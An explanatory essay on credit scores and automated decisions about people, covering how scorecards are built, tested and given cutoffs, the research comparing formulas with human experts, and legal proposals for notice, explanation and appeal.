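# Credit scores and other automated decisions about people: how they work, how they are challenged, and what they teach about delegating public judgement

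## What automated scoring decides, and how a credit score is made

A credit score is a number, computed from a person's borrowing history, that is used to rank people by how likely they are to repay. Lenders in the United States have used such scores since the late 1950s to decide who may borrow and at what price. The technique of fitting a formula to past cases and applying it to new ones has since spread well beyond lending, but credit scoring remains the longest-running example of organisations delegating judgements about people to a formula. People who study this history draw different lessons from it. Some would let the formula decide, some would accept automation as long as the people affected have rights they can enforce, and some would stop using predictions to make decisions about individuals.

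In an ordinary case, with invented numbers, a woman applies online for a $6,000 loan. The lender's software sends her name, address and Social Security number to a credit bureau, a company that collects and sells records of borrowing and repayment. Her credit file shows that she owes 60% of the limit on her card, was once more than ninety days late on a payment three years ago, has an oldest account of six years, and has applied for credit twice in the past year. A formula turns those entries into a score of 566. The lender's cutoff, the score at which the outcome changes, is 574, so the software refuses her application, which no employee ever reads. US law obliges the lender to send her a notice with the main reasons for the refusal.

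The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) lists four sources for the file behind that refusal: creditors, who report balances, limits and late payments for each account; public records such as bankruptcies; collection agencies; and the bureau's own record of who has asked to see the file. The file does not include race, religion, sex or marital status. It also does not include the score, which the bureau recalculates each time a lender asks for it. Reporting is voluntary, and each of the three national bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) has its own rules for matching an item to a person, so one borrower can have three somewhat different files and three different scores.

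Organisations use similar scores for many other decisions. Car insurers predict claims from credit histories and set premiums accordingly. beSpacific's *FTC Releases Report on Effects of Credit-Based Insurance Scores* records that the Federal Trade Commission reported to Congress on this practice in 2007. Landlords screen tenants, phone companies decide who must pay a deposit, employers rank job applicants, and welfare agencies choose which claims to check for fraud. In many American courts, judges have a risk score when they set bail. The predicted event may be unpaid rent, a false claim or a missed court date, but the method is much the same.

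### From the credit manager to the bureau score

Before scoring, credit managers at banks and department stores decided who got credit. Part of their job, the media scholar Josh Lauer explains in Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms* (2022), was to guess whether an applicant was organised, mature and responsible. A manager could reject someone on suspicion of drinking, or because of their race, their sex or, for women, their marital status. Even without prejudice, two officers with different experience could weigh the same facts differently. Many also set separate requirements, the Federal Reserve Board notes, such as a maximum ratio of debt to income. An applicant who failed one might be rejected before their other strengths were considered.

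A few retailers and mail-order firms tried scoring applicants numerically instead. The economist David Durand had published a statistical study of instalment borrowers in 1941, and the mail-order house Spiegel's had a manual scoring system in the 1950s. The version that spread came from two operations researchers, William Fair and Earl Isaac, who founded a company in San Rafael, California, in 1956 with about $2,400. *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* (Poon, 2007) reconstructs the company's early years from interviews with former staff. Fair and Isaac wrote to fifty of the country's largest consumer lenders to explain their idea, and only American Investment, a finance company in St. Louis, replied. It received the first commercial scorecards in 1958, and by 1960 the pair had a system for all 800 of its offices.

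Early credit scorecards were actual cards. A clerk asked each question, found the answer on the card, wrote down the points printed beside it, and added up the points at the end. The clerks had no calculators and couldn't be expected to multiply at the counter, so the model had to be a sum, and scorecards have kept that form ever since.

Making a scorecard took a good deal of manual labour. Analysts travelled to loan offices in suburban shopping centres and photographed handwritten ledger cards page by page, and women working from home for a few cents per application translated the entries into codes for punch cards. A finished scorecard cost roughly $32,000 and applied only to one lender's customers. A person could therefore be a good risk at one lender and a poor one at another, since each scorecard summarised that lender's own experience. Poon emphasises that nobody at that stage had a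 single score that applied across lenders. I think this emphasis is right, because it counts against reading a score as a fact about a person.

In the late 1970s Fair and Isaac's company began to build scorecards from credit bureau data alone, at first to help banks choose whom to send credit card offers. Banks had been using long lists of knock-out rules, any one of which could remove a prospect, and so they excluded many people who would have repaid. A score let strength in one part of the file make up for weakness in another. The first widely available scores of this general kind appeared in 1987. In 1989 the company released the FICO score, which any lender could buy without commissioning its own model, and by 1991 all three bureaus sold a version. The company scaled the versions so that a given number meant the same level of risk at each bureau.

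Mortgages made the FICO score a national standard. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from lenders, so their preferences shape what lenders do. Accounts of their 1995 decision differ. Marketplace reports that they decided every mortgage application would need a FICO score, while the Federal Reserve Board writes only that they recommended FICO along with a rival bankruptcy score. *What Lenders See* (Poon, 2012) recounts how automated underwriting software then built the score into the whole industry. Borrowers could not see their own scores until the early 2000s, after brokers had begun to blame FICO for refusals and California had passed legislation. *The History of the FICO® Score* (Kaufman, 2018), published on FICO's own site, claims that 90% of top lenders use the score.

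### Which scores US mortgage lenders may use

For decades Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac accepted scores from a single model, now known as Classic FICO. A 2018 law required their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), to set up a process for validating newer models, and in 2022 the agency approved FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, the latter from a company that the three bureaus own jointly. Both use trended data, which show how a borrower's balances change over time, while Classic FICO uses a snapshot. Both also count rent payments when the file contains them. According to FHFA's *Credit Scores*, the agency first planned to make lenders deliver both new scores with every loan, but in July 2025 it announced an interim policy that would let lenders choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0.

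The choice took effect in 2026. In April the two companies began accepting VantageScore loans from a limited group of lenders, and the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures mortgages, announced that it would permit both newer models, according to HUD's *Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition*. In September FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, ordered Fannie and Freddie to open VantageScore to every lender. The order ended a pilot capped at 50 lenders, according to *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately* (Once, 2026). That month 37% of the conventional applications created in Fannie Mae's underwriting software included a VantageScore 4.0, according to Fannie Mae's *Credit Score Models and Reports Initiative*.

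Under the regulator's timetable of 24 November 2026, FICO 10T is due to enter a pilot in December 2027 and general use in September 2028, when Classic FICO retires (Baynes, 2026, *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement*). These dates are targets and may slip. The FHA will accept both newer scores sooner, for cases opened from 1 January 2027 (Once, 2026, *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*). For now, a lender selling a mortgage to Fannie or Freddie chooses Classic FICO or VantageScore 4.0 for each loan, and must use the same model for every borrower on that loan. Another model, VantageScore 5.0, came out in July 2026 (Finkelstein, 2026, *Over 70 mortgage lenders now signed up for FICO 10T*).

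The choice between a FICO score and a VantageScore can matter to a borrower. An executive at United Wholesale Mortgage told Once that some people had a FICO score of, say, 642 and a VantageScore of 708, and that the higher score moved them into a cheaper fee band and saved them thousands of dollars. A loan originator in the same article expected the reverse for people with long, full credit files like her own. The two scores also differ in whom they can cover. American Action Forum's *Credit Scores* explains that a FICO score requires at least six months of credit history and a VantageScore does not.

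Two models can give the same risk different scores, just as two thermometers can use different scales, so the 66 points do not measure how much was newly learned about the borrower. When the scales differ, a fee table written for one model will misprice loans scored on the other. The executive spoke in September, and on the 30th of that month Fannie and Freddie adjusted their upfront fees to align them across the two models, so some of the savings he described may since have disappeared.

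### How a scorecard is built

A model builder starts with old loans and collects the information available about each at the outset and what had become of it some time later, commonly 18 to 24 months. The builder then labels every loan good or bad, which requires choosing a definition of bad. In the early days, Poon found, one firm might label a loan bad after a single missed payment and another only after three months without any payment. The definition matters because the score predicts whatever the builder chose to call bad.

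Defaults are scarce, so model builders oversample them, and a traditional rule of thumb is to use at least 1,500 bad loans. They must correct for the oversampling later, or every predicted risk will be too high. A lender's own files also contain outcomes only for the people it lent to, and no sampling of those files can show how the people it refused would have done.

Next the builder turns the raw entries into what the trade calls characteristics, and divides most of them into ranges. Card use, for example, might become "below 50% of the limit", "50 to 90%" and "above 90%". A credit file can yield hundreds of characteristics, but many overlap, and a typical model keeps eight to fifteen. For the FICO score, Fair Isaac told the Federal Reserve Board that payment history supplied about 35% of the predictive accuracy, indebtedness 30%, length of history 15%, and the types of credit and the search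 for new credit about 10% each. Builders often fit separate scorecards for different groups, such as people with very short files and people with a serious default on record, because the same entry can mean different things in each group.

The weights usually come from logistic regression, a standard method for predicting an outcome with two possible values. It works with odds: if 20 people repay for each one who defaults, the odds of repayment are 20 to 1. The model takes the natural logarithm of the odds and treats it as a sum:

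ln(odds of repayment) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Each x is 1 if the applicant falls in a particular range and 0 if not. A computer searches for the values of b that make the observed pattern of good and bad loans in the sample most probable. The formula uses a logarithm because it turns multiplication into addition. An entry that doubles the odds of repayment adds the same amount to the sum whatever else is in the file, so a clerk could work out the score by hand.

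Log-odds are awkward to read, so the last step converts them to a friendlier scale. One such scale is

Score = 487 + 28.85 × ln(odds of repayment)

By convention, the two constants make odds of 50 to 1 score 600 and each additional 20 points double the odds. Odds of 20 to 1 score about 574 (573.6 before rounding the constants). FICO and VantageScore use their own scales, so this formula does not give real FICO scores. The builder multiplies each entry's b by 28.85 to get its points. The small invented scorecard below uses this scale, with the woman's points in the last column.

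| Entry in the credit file | Points available | Hers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 500 | 500 |
| Card balance as a share of the limit | below 50%: 40; 50–90%: 18; above 90%: 0 | 18 |
| Last payment over 90 days late | never: 52; over two years ago: 26; more recent: 0 | 26 |
| Age of oldest account | over 8 years: 30; 2–8 years: 14; under 2 years: 0 | 14 |
| Applications for credit in the past year | none or one: 20; two or three: 8; four or more: 0 | 8 |
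| Total | | 566 |

Her score of 566 corresponds to odds of about 15 to 1 that she will repay, or a 6% chance of default. If she paid her card down below half its limit, she would gain 22 points and clear the cutoff, even with the old late payment still on file.

### Testing the score

A formula can fit the loans it was built from but predict poorly on new ones. Builders therefore set aside part of the sample, called the hold-out, test the finished model on it, and drop characteristics that predict nothing there. They have to check two things with this test, and a score can pass on one and fail on the other.

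One test of a credit score is whether it puts people in the right order. The usual measure is AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen good borrower outranks a randomly chosen bad one. Suppose three good borrowers score 620, 590 and 560, and two bad ones score 575 and 540. The good borrower scores higher in five of the six possible good–bad pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A random ranking would average 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1. Credit modellers have also long used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap, over all possible scores, between the share of bad borrowers and the share of good borrowers at or below that score. In this example the gap is largest at 575. Both bad borrowers and one of the three good ones score 575 or lower, so the gap is 100% minus 33%, or 67 percentage points.

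The other question is whether the model is calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the people given a 10% risk do default. AUC cannot detect poor calibration because it depends only on how the model ranks people. Adding 20 points to everyone's score leaves the ranking unchanged, but the formula then overstates everyone's odds of repayment by a factor of two. Conversely, if 5% of all borrowers default, a model that gives every applicant a 5% risk is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish safer applicants from riskier ones.

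Real FICO scores clearly rank people by risk. In figures Fair Isaac supplied for the 2007 report, about 40% of new accounts opened by people scoring below 520 went seriously bad, compared with fewer than 1% at 760 or above. Calibration needs more upkeep than ranking because the default rate at a given score can change with the economy. Builders typically re-estimate their models every couple of years, and sooner after a turbulent period.

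### From score to cutoff

To decide who gets a loan, the lender also needs to know how much it loses by lending to someone who defaults and by refusing someone who would repay. Suppose a default costs it $5,000 and a loan repaid in full earns it $250. Twenty repaid loans then cover one default, so the lender breaks even when the odds of repayment are 20 to 1, which is a score of 574 on the scale above. Lending to the woman who scored 566 would lose it about $70 on average.

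Calibration also matters here. If the scores were 20 points too high, applicants at the cutoff would actually have odds of 10 to 1, and the lender would lose an average of more than $200 on each of them, with no change in its AUC.

Of every 100 applicants with her score, about 94 would repay, but the lender turns down all 100. The 94 are false positives, people flagged as a risk for whom the predicted event would not have happened. The lender doesn't count their loss, but a credit union, which belongs to its members, might. Suppose a good borrower it refuses has to pay $250 more for the loan elsewhere, so that approving her is worth $500 to the credit union and the member together. Suppose also that a default costs the member $2,500 in fees and lost access to credit, on top of the lender's $5,000. The break-even odds become 7,500 divided by 500, or 15 to 1, and the cutoff falls to 565, so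 the woman gets her loan.

The file, the formula and the 6% risk are the same in both cases. Data produced the prediction, but someone had to decide whose losses to count when setting the cutoff, and more data about repayment would not settle that. A lender could also move the cutoff by charging more. If a good loan earned $500, a lender counting only its own losses would break even at odds of 10 to 1, or a score of 554, provided the higher price did not push more people into default. In practice each lender sets its own cutoffs and price bands to suit its business, and the Federal Reserve Board found no universal threshold for acceptable risk. Fair and Isaac's early customers also had to choose a cutoff, because a better ranking let them either lend as much as before with fewer defaults or lend more at the old default rate.

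### Rules, predictions and advice

Software can also refuse people without predicting anything. A welfare agency's program that stops a payment when recorded income passes the legal limit is applying a fixed rule written by people. In lending, fixed rules and predictions are sometimes grouped together. The full *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* mentions in a footnote that a creditor may use a rigid system of rules not derived from statistics, and the report still counts this as credit scoring.

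The difference affects how people can object. A person cut off by the income rule can argue that the recorded income is wrong, that the programmer misread the law, or that the law itself is bad. The woman with 566 may find that every entry in her file is correct. She may still be one of the 94 who would have repaid, but no document could prove it, because the 6% describes people with files like hers and the predicted event has not happened. Most automated lending uses both methods. A formula learned from data produces the score, and a fixed rule, the cutoff, turns the score into a decision.

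It also matters who acts on the score. Lenders often use the score alone to choose who gets a credit card offer. In manual underwriting, the score is one item among several, and a loan officer who reads the file may notice an error that a formula would include in its calculation. A bail score is formally advice, since the judge may set it aside. An automated decision, in the strict sense, is one that software makes without any human weighing the case, as in the refusal at 566. That score would have been advice if the lender had sent everyone within 20 points of its cutoff to an underwriter with the power to approve, and the underwriter had called the woman to ask about the late payment three years ago.

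## The case for letting a formula decide

Sending the woman's file to an underwriter seems kinder than refusing her automatically, and an underwriter can ask questions that a scorecard can't. Researchers have been testing since the 1920s whether human judgement is also more accurate than a formula. Their results are the main support for the view that a formula should decide and people should mostly leave its answer alone. Bishop and Trout, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, call the central claim the Golden Rule of Predictive Modeling: on the same evidence, statistical rules are "at least as reliable as, and are typically more reliable than," human experts. The rule can hold even when formulas predict rather badly, as long as the experts do no better.

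### Meehl's comparison

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, asked how best to turn a set of facts about a person into a forecast. In the clinical method, an expert thinks the facts over, and in the statistical method, a clerk puts them into an equation or looks them up in a table. The facts can be of any kind, so the equation can include a psychiatrist's impression of a patient.

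In one of the studies Meehl reviewed, a clerk predicted the first-term grades of 162 Minnesota freshmen from their high-school rank and an aptitude score. Counsellors, most of them with doctorates, made the same predictions using both numbers, further tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. Among the women, the two sets of forecasts were almost equally good. Among the men, the counsellors' forecasts correlated with the actual grades at 0.35 and the clerk's at 0.45, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Meehl wrote in 1954 that the methods did not differ significantly. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) calls the men's gap significant. With only 73 men in the sample, the 1954 conclusion looks safer, but on either reading the interviews and extra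 tests had not made the counsellors' forecasts better than the clerk's.

An older study of Illinois parolees counted how many of 21 factors were in each prisoner's favour. When two prison psychiatrists predicted success on parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 76% for predictions based on the count. When they predicted failure, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 69%. The psychiatrists could also decline to make a prediction in doubtful cases, while the count covered everyone.

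Meehl found 16 to 20 such studies, depending on how strictly he chose them, and in all but one the statistical method did at least as well as the clinicians. According to the extracts in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he cautioned that nearly all the studies predicted success in training, reoffending, or recovery from psychosis, and that little was known about how skilled the clinicians were.

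### Formulas with the wrong weights

An ordinary regression chooses the weights that best fit past cases. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) asked how well a formula would do if its weights were not fitted this way. He and his colleague B. Corrigan took data from earlier studies, put the variables on a common scale, and fixed only the direction of each one, so that, for example, a higher test score always counted in a student's favour. They drew the size of each weight at random, ten thousand times for each data set. They also tried giving every variable the same weight. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and outcome in four of the studies.

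| Outcome | Human judges | Formula imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in psychiatric patients | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year graduate grades, judges from Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judges from Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

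Even random weights did better than the human judges in every row. For the second column of figures, researchers fitted an equation to the judge's own predictions, without using the real outcomes, and the equation still predicted better than the judge. The most likely reason is that the equation is consistent. A person may take a weak test score seriously in one file and overlook it in the next, while an equation gives it the same weight every time. The judges' particular weights seem to have contributed little, since random ones did about as well.

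People still had to choose the variables and know whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. Dawes thinks experts are good at this but poor at combining the variables into an overall judgement. He cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded the features they saw, and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but an equation using the same doctors' coded features did predict survival.

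A little algebra shows why the exact weights matter so little. Suppose two unrelated facts, X and Y, each have a variance of 1. One formula counts Y double (X + 2Y) and the other counts X double (2X + Y). Each formula then has a variance of 5, and their covariance is 4, so their correlation is 4/5, or 0.8. Two people who disagree about which fact should count double will still rank most applicants in much the same order, though an applicant near the cutoff could pass under one formula and fail under the other.

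In a 1976 study that Dawes cites, 43 bank loan officers saw five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and had to pick the 30 that would go bankrupt within three years. On average, they classified 74% of the firms correctly. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% correctly, a better result than 31 of the 43 officers achieved. Dawes reports no test of that ratio on other firms, so part of its lead may be luck, but in earlier work fitted formulas had classified about 78% of new cases correctly. The officers also had only the ratios to work from and could not question anyone at the firms.

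### The count across 136 studies

Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled research published since the 1920s. They found 136 studies in English that predicted health or human behaviour and gave the accuracy of at least one human judgement and one mechanical procedure for the same people. The formula never had more information than the experts, and in most studies it had less. The studies contained 617 comparisons, so the team took the median difference within each study to keep those with dozens of comparisons from dominating. They counted one method as better only when the gap was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct.

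Grove and Meehl report that, by this standard, the formula did better in 64 studies, the experts did better in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. The experts' training and experience made no real difference, and the eight studies in which they did better had no field or profession in common. Grove and colleagues put the average advantage of mechanical prediction across all the studies at about 10%.

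So formulas tied with experts as often as they beat them. Grove and Meehl would choose the formula in a tie because it is usually cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least twelve times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. Their choice is sensible if cost is the only other consideration, but an applicant who wanted a chance to explain herself might prefer the expert.

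### The argument from noise

Inconsistency can also be unfair, even when it does little harm to average accuracy. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein make this argument in their 2021 book *Noise*. By noise they mean unwanted variation among judgements that ought to agree. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman illustrates the idea with several people guessing how long a kitchen renovation will take. Their average error is bias, and the scatter of their guesses is noise. The two add up in a simple way:

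average squared error = bias² + noise²

where noise is the standard deviation of the errors. If a policy should cost $10,000 and two underwriters quote $8,000 and $12,000, their bias is zero, but both prices are $2,000 out. The insurer loses money on the low quote and may lose the customer with the high one, so the mistakes do not cancel.

Researchers measured noise at a large insurer by giving 48 underwriters the same cases to price. Executives had expected differences of around 10%. The median difference between two underwriters was 55%, and claims adjusters in the same company differed by 43%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. A typical pair of underwriters was therefore as far apart as one who charges $9,500 a year and another who charges $16,700, an example from Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem Noise* in which the gap is 55% of the average. Judges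 showed similar scatter in a study where the average sentence was seven years. Two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years, according to Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*.

A formula gives the same file the same score every time. Consistency isn't enough, since a lender that refused everybody would be perfectly consistent. The case for formulas also depends on the evidence that they are at least as accurate as people. Credit scoring also has some noise. If a borrower's mortgage rate depends on which bureau or model the lender happened to use, she has much the same complaint as the customer whose underwriter happened to quote $16,700.

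### Examining a formula

Sunstein and three co-authors had already defended algorithms on different grounds in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019). The paper starts from the difficulty of proving that a person discriminated. A loan officer who turns down a Black applicant can point to the applicant's debts, and may sincerely believe they were the reason. Nobody can test this by showing the officer the same application with only the race changed, because the officer would remember the first reading.

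An examiner can do something close to this with a formula. On the woman's scorecard, for instance, lowering her card balance raises her score, and changing her address has no effect. The examiner can make the same changes for thousands of applicants. The builders of a formula must also specify things a loan officer can leave vague, such as which loans count as bad and where the cutoff lies, and an outsider can question those choices.

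Kleinberg and colleagues accept that algorithms can be opaque, even mathematically, and say the benefits depend on having the right requirements in place. An examiner without access to the formula and the data behind it is not much better off than one interviewing the loan officer. Altering entries one at a time can also miss problems. A credit file has no entry for race to alter, but other entries may still put one racial group at a disadvantage. To find that, the examiner has to compare results across groups.

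### Broken legs

People often object that a formula can't capture what is particular about them. Dawes overheard a young woman at a fair complain that a psychology department had rejected her on numbers alone, without an interview. "How can they possibly tell what I'm like?" she asked. His answer was that they couldn't, even with an interview. He thought it unethical to claim otherwise without evidence.

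Meehl had already described a stronger version of the objection in 1954. Suppose an equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, and the researcher then learns that the professor has just broken his leg and is in a hip cast. It would be absurd to stick with 84%. No formula can include every fact of this kind, and although each is rare, together they may affect a good number of people.

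Meehl and Grove reply with arithmetic. Suppose an expert and a formula each make yes-or-no forecasts about 1,000 people and disagree on 200. They are right or wrong together on the other 800, and exactly one of them is right on each of the 200, so an expert who was right on more than 100 of those would have the better record. Studies hardly ever find this. Meehl and Grove conclude that experts who think they have spotted a broken leg tend to be wrong. This is a little too strong, because in the 64 tied studies the experts would have been right in about half of the disagreements. In one early study, the forecasters did have the formula's answer. Pollock notes that counsellors who knew an equation's forecast of a student's grades tended to do worse than the equation, although the result was only borderline significant.

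Grove and Meehl acknowledge a further gap in the arithmetic. Many disagreements arise because the expert weighs ordinary facts inconsistently, not because of any special fact. Suppose that 30 of the 200 disagreements involve real broken legs, and that the expert is right in 25 of those but in only 70 of the other 170. The expert is then right in 95 cases and the formula in 105. Following the formula except in the 30 broken-leg cases would give the right answer in 125. Experts could therefore do worse than formulas overall and still be worth listening to occasionally. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had tested this. They advised overriding a formula rarely and only for clear-cut reasons.

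Meehl's example is clear-cut because anyone can see the cast, and everyone knows that it keeps people at home. Facts in lending are usually less decisive. Suppose the underwriter phones the woman with a score of 566 and learns that she was in hospital when she fell behind on her payments. A hospital bill could prove the stay, but not how much more often people with that explanation repay than other people with an old late payment. The lender could find out by recording such explanations and tracking the loans. If the explanations did predict repayment, the lender could add them to the scorecard.

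Dawes also worries about fairness to the other applicants. If a department admits someone with a low score because of a special talent, it has to reject someone with a higher score whose talents nobody looked for. This argument is persuasive when places are limited, as in graduate school, but a lender with money available can approve both applicants.

### A measurable outcome and an agreed aim

Researchers can compare a formula with an expert only if they can later find out who was right, as they can with grades, bankruptcies and missed payments. Dawes would use formulas even where researchers can't make that comparison. His example is "professional self-actualization", which nobody can measure until decades after a student applies, and he suggests simply combining test scores, grades and letters of recommendation. That may be sensible, but nobody could check whether the formula predicted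 better than the admissions committee. Even a recorded outcome can be partly a matter of opinion. In the last row of the table, the formulas were predicting what professors thought of their students.

People also have to agree on what the decision is for. Dawes describes a 1974 dispute in Denver, where the police wanted a new type of bullet and civil liberties groups objected. Two researchers asked the policymakers what mattered to them, and the answers came down to stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders. The researchers had ballistics experts rate each bullet on those three points. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each point should count, so the researchers weighted them equally. The city adopted the top-scoring bullet, which stopped attackers better than the one in use and was less likely to injure people than either that bullet or the one the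 police chief had recommended.

Luckily for Denver, one bullet was better than the old one in both respects. Choosing a credit cutoff is harder because the interests of lender and borrower conflict, and studies of predictive accuracy can't determine whose losses should count.

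## The case for automation under enforceable rights

The evidence for formulas concerns their average accuracy, but the woman with a score of 566 may be objecting to a specific error, such as a late payment in her file that belongs to a stranger with a similar name. Even a scorecard that beats every loan officer in the country will give her the wrong score each time she applies until that error is corrected. Many legal scholars therefore accept automated calculation as long as the person affected keeps four things: notice of the decision, the reasons for it, a way to correct mistakes, and an appeal to someone who can change the outcome. This position is compatible with Meehl's findings, but its defenders have to show that people can use these rights in practice.

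### Due process for software

Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) set out an early version of this view for government agencies. The US Constitution requires an agency to give people notice and a chance to be heard before taking away their liberty or property, including benefits the law entitles them to. Citron argued that software was undermining both protections. Colorado's benefits system kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step of a decision, so the agency could tell people little about why their payments had stopped. Between 2004 and 2007, the system's programmers also wrote more than 900 incorrect rules into the code. One rule used income limits that appeared in no law to deny Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer, who could hardly have known that the code was at fault.

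Citron's main remedy is an audit trail, a record of each fact the software used and each rule it applied. With this record, the agency can tell a claimant which rule stopped her payment, and a hearing officer can check that rule against the law. Citron would also have independent experts write test cases with known right answers, which agencies would run before launch and after every change of policy. Hearing officers would learn to expect errors from computers and would have to explain any reliance on a computer's answer. Citron would keep some decisions out of software, such as those where the law lets people plead extenuating circumstances.

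Courts might object to the cost of examining the code. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), they have weighed the cost of an extra procedure against what the person stands to lose and how much the procedure would reduce the risk of error. Suppose, hypothetically, that a claimant stands to lose $3,000 and a $40,000 expert would raise her chance of a correct result from 50% to 90%. The expected benefit is 40% of $3,000, or $1,200, and the expert costs about 33 times as much.

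Citron replies that this sum leaves out everyone else affected by the same fault. If the fault would affect 1,000 people, the expected benefit is $1.2 million, and the agency pays the expert only once. By contrast, a full hearing before every school suspension costs money each time, which is partly why the Supreme Court declined in 1975 to require such hearings for short suspensions. Citron's argument works only for shared errors, because an expert who finds that a clerk mistyped one claimant's income helps only that claimant.

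In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) extend these ideas to credit bureaus and other private scorers. The constitutional duty binds only government, so they appeal to the values behind it. Under their proposals, many of which would need legislation, people could inspect and correct the data a company gathers about them and learn where it came from. The score's calculation would ideally be public, or at least open to confidential review. The company would tell people whenever it passed on their scores, and scoring systems used in critical areas such as employment, insurance and health care would need a licence and audits.

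### Reasons and plans

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that even an institution that usually decides correctly owes people explanations, because they have an interest in "informed self-advocacy". They need to know an institution's rules to plan around them, and how it applied those rules to them to defend their interests when something goes wrong. Her argument concerns institutions that hold power over people who can't realistically avoid them. Borrowers can't easily avoid the three credit bureaus by switching lenders, because the next lender will probably buy their files from the same bureaus.

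To show why borrowers need to plan, Citron and Pasquale describe a woman whose bill is thirty days overdue. She can pay it now with a payday loan at a very high interest rate, or work overtime and pay it a little later. If the delay would lower her credit score by 100 points, the loan may be worth taking, but if it would lower it by only five, the loan probably isn't. They propose software that would let borrowers test such choices, much as Canada let would-be immigrants estimate their points under different scenarios. Bureaus revise their models, so an estimate might not hold next month, but they suggest that bureaus could at least show how a choice would have affected the score under earlier versions.

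Information that helps someone plan may not help her challenge a decision. "Pay your card down below half the limit" is useful advice for the woman with a score of 566 whether or not the lender was right to refuse her, but it doesn't help her show that the lender was wrong.

### Where a challenge can break down

Matthew Stewart's *Beyond Explanation* (2026) builds on this difference and identifies five points at which a challenge can fail. A gap at any one of them is enough to stop the challenge. The table applies them to the woman's loan, assuming the late payment in her file is a mistake.

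| What is missing | What happens to her | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A reason | The lender says only that it has refused her. | A notice with reasons |
| Evidence | The lender mentions a late payment, but she can't check the entry or find out whether it changed the result. | Access to the data, to similar cases and to tests of the system |
| A forum | She finds a bank statement that proves she paid on time, but nobody at the lender hears appeals. | A right of appeal |
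| A standard | A manager hears her appeal, but no rule says what would justify approving her. | Published criteria |
| A remedy | The bureau admits the mistake and leaves it in her file. | A duty to correct the record and reconsider the loan |

US lenders already have to give reasons, and borrowers can dispute entries in their files, with mixed results. Stewart thinks researchers and lawmakers have focused mostly on explanations and neglected the later stages.

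A standard may be the hardest of the five to supply. If the late payment was recorded by mistake, everyone can agree on what a correct file would look like. But if she really did pay late because she was in hospital, the data are correct and her objection is that the formula left something out. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* recommends a right to present such facts. In its example, the legal test for a disability benefit is "medical necessity", and a claimant should be able to meet that test with evidence the software ignores. That test exists independently of the software, whereas a lender may have no standard except its cutoff, which leaves the reviewer to rely on a hunch.

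*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) classifies possible rights to contest a decision by whether the law sets precise rules or broad standards, and by whether it emphasises procedure or substantive rights. A law that gave lenders thirty days to answer an appeal would be a precise rule about procedure. A rejected applicant could receive an answer on day 29 and still not know what would have changed the outcome. A ban on counting debts that the credit bureau can't verify would be just as precise, but it would also give the applicant grounds to win the appeal.

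Who can enforce a rule also matters. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) points out that North Carolina's framework directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but expressly creates no enforceable right. An official who forgets to send the notice may have to answer to a superior, but not to the person who should have received it. The paper also reports that a 2024 federal memorandum told agencies to provide notice, an opt-out, human review and appeal, and that its April 2025 replacement kept appeal and human oversight but dropped notice and the opt-out. Someone who doesn't know that software played a part in a decision is unlikely to appeal on that ground.

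### The 168 cases

To find out whether evidence matters more than explanation, Stewart collected 168 challenges to algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025, including lawsuits, settlements and regulators' actions. The cases covered hiring, credit, housing, health care, criminal justice, public benefits and online platforms. He recorded how much the challengers had been able to learn about each system, on a scale from nothing, to its outputs or overall patterns, to its inputs and logic. He counted a case as a success if it produced a judgment, an injunction, a formal finding against the defendant or a settlement of at least $50,000.

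By this measure, 101 of the 109 resolved cases with some access to evidence succeeded, compared with 1 of the 11 without it. That one success came when California reversed mass lockouts from its unemployment system after a public outcry. Another 48 cases were still running. Explanations made no visible difference. Among challengers with evidence, 34 of 36 succeeded when the organisation had given detailed reasons, and 33 of 35 when it had given none. All four challengers who had detailed reasons but no evidence lost.

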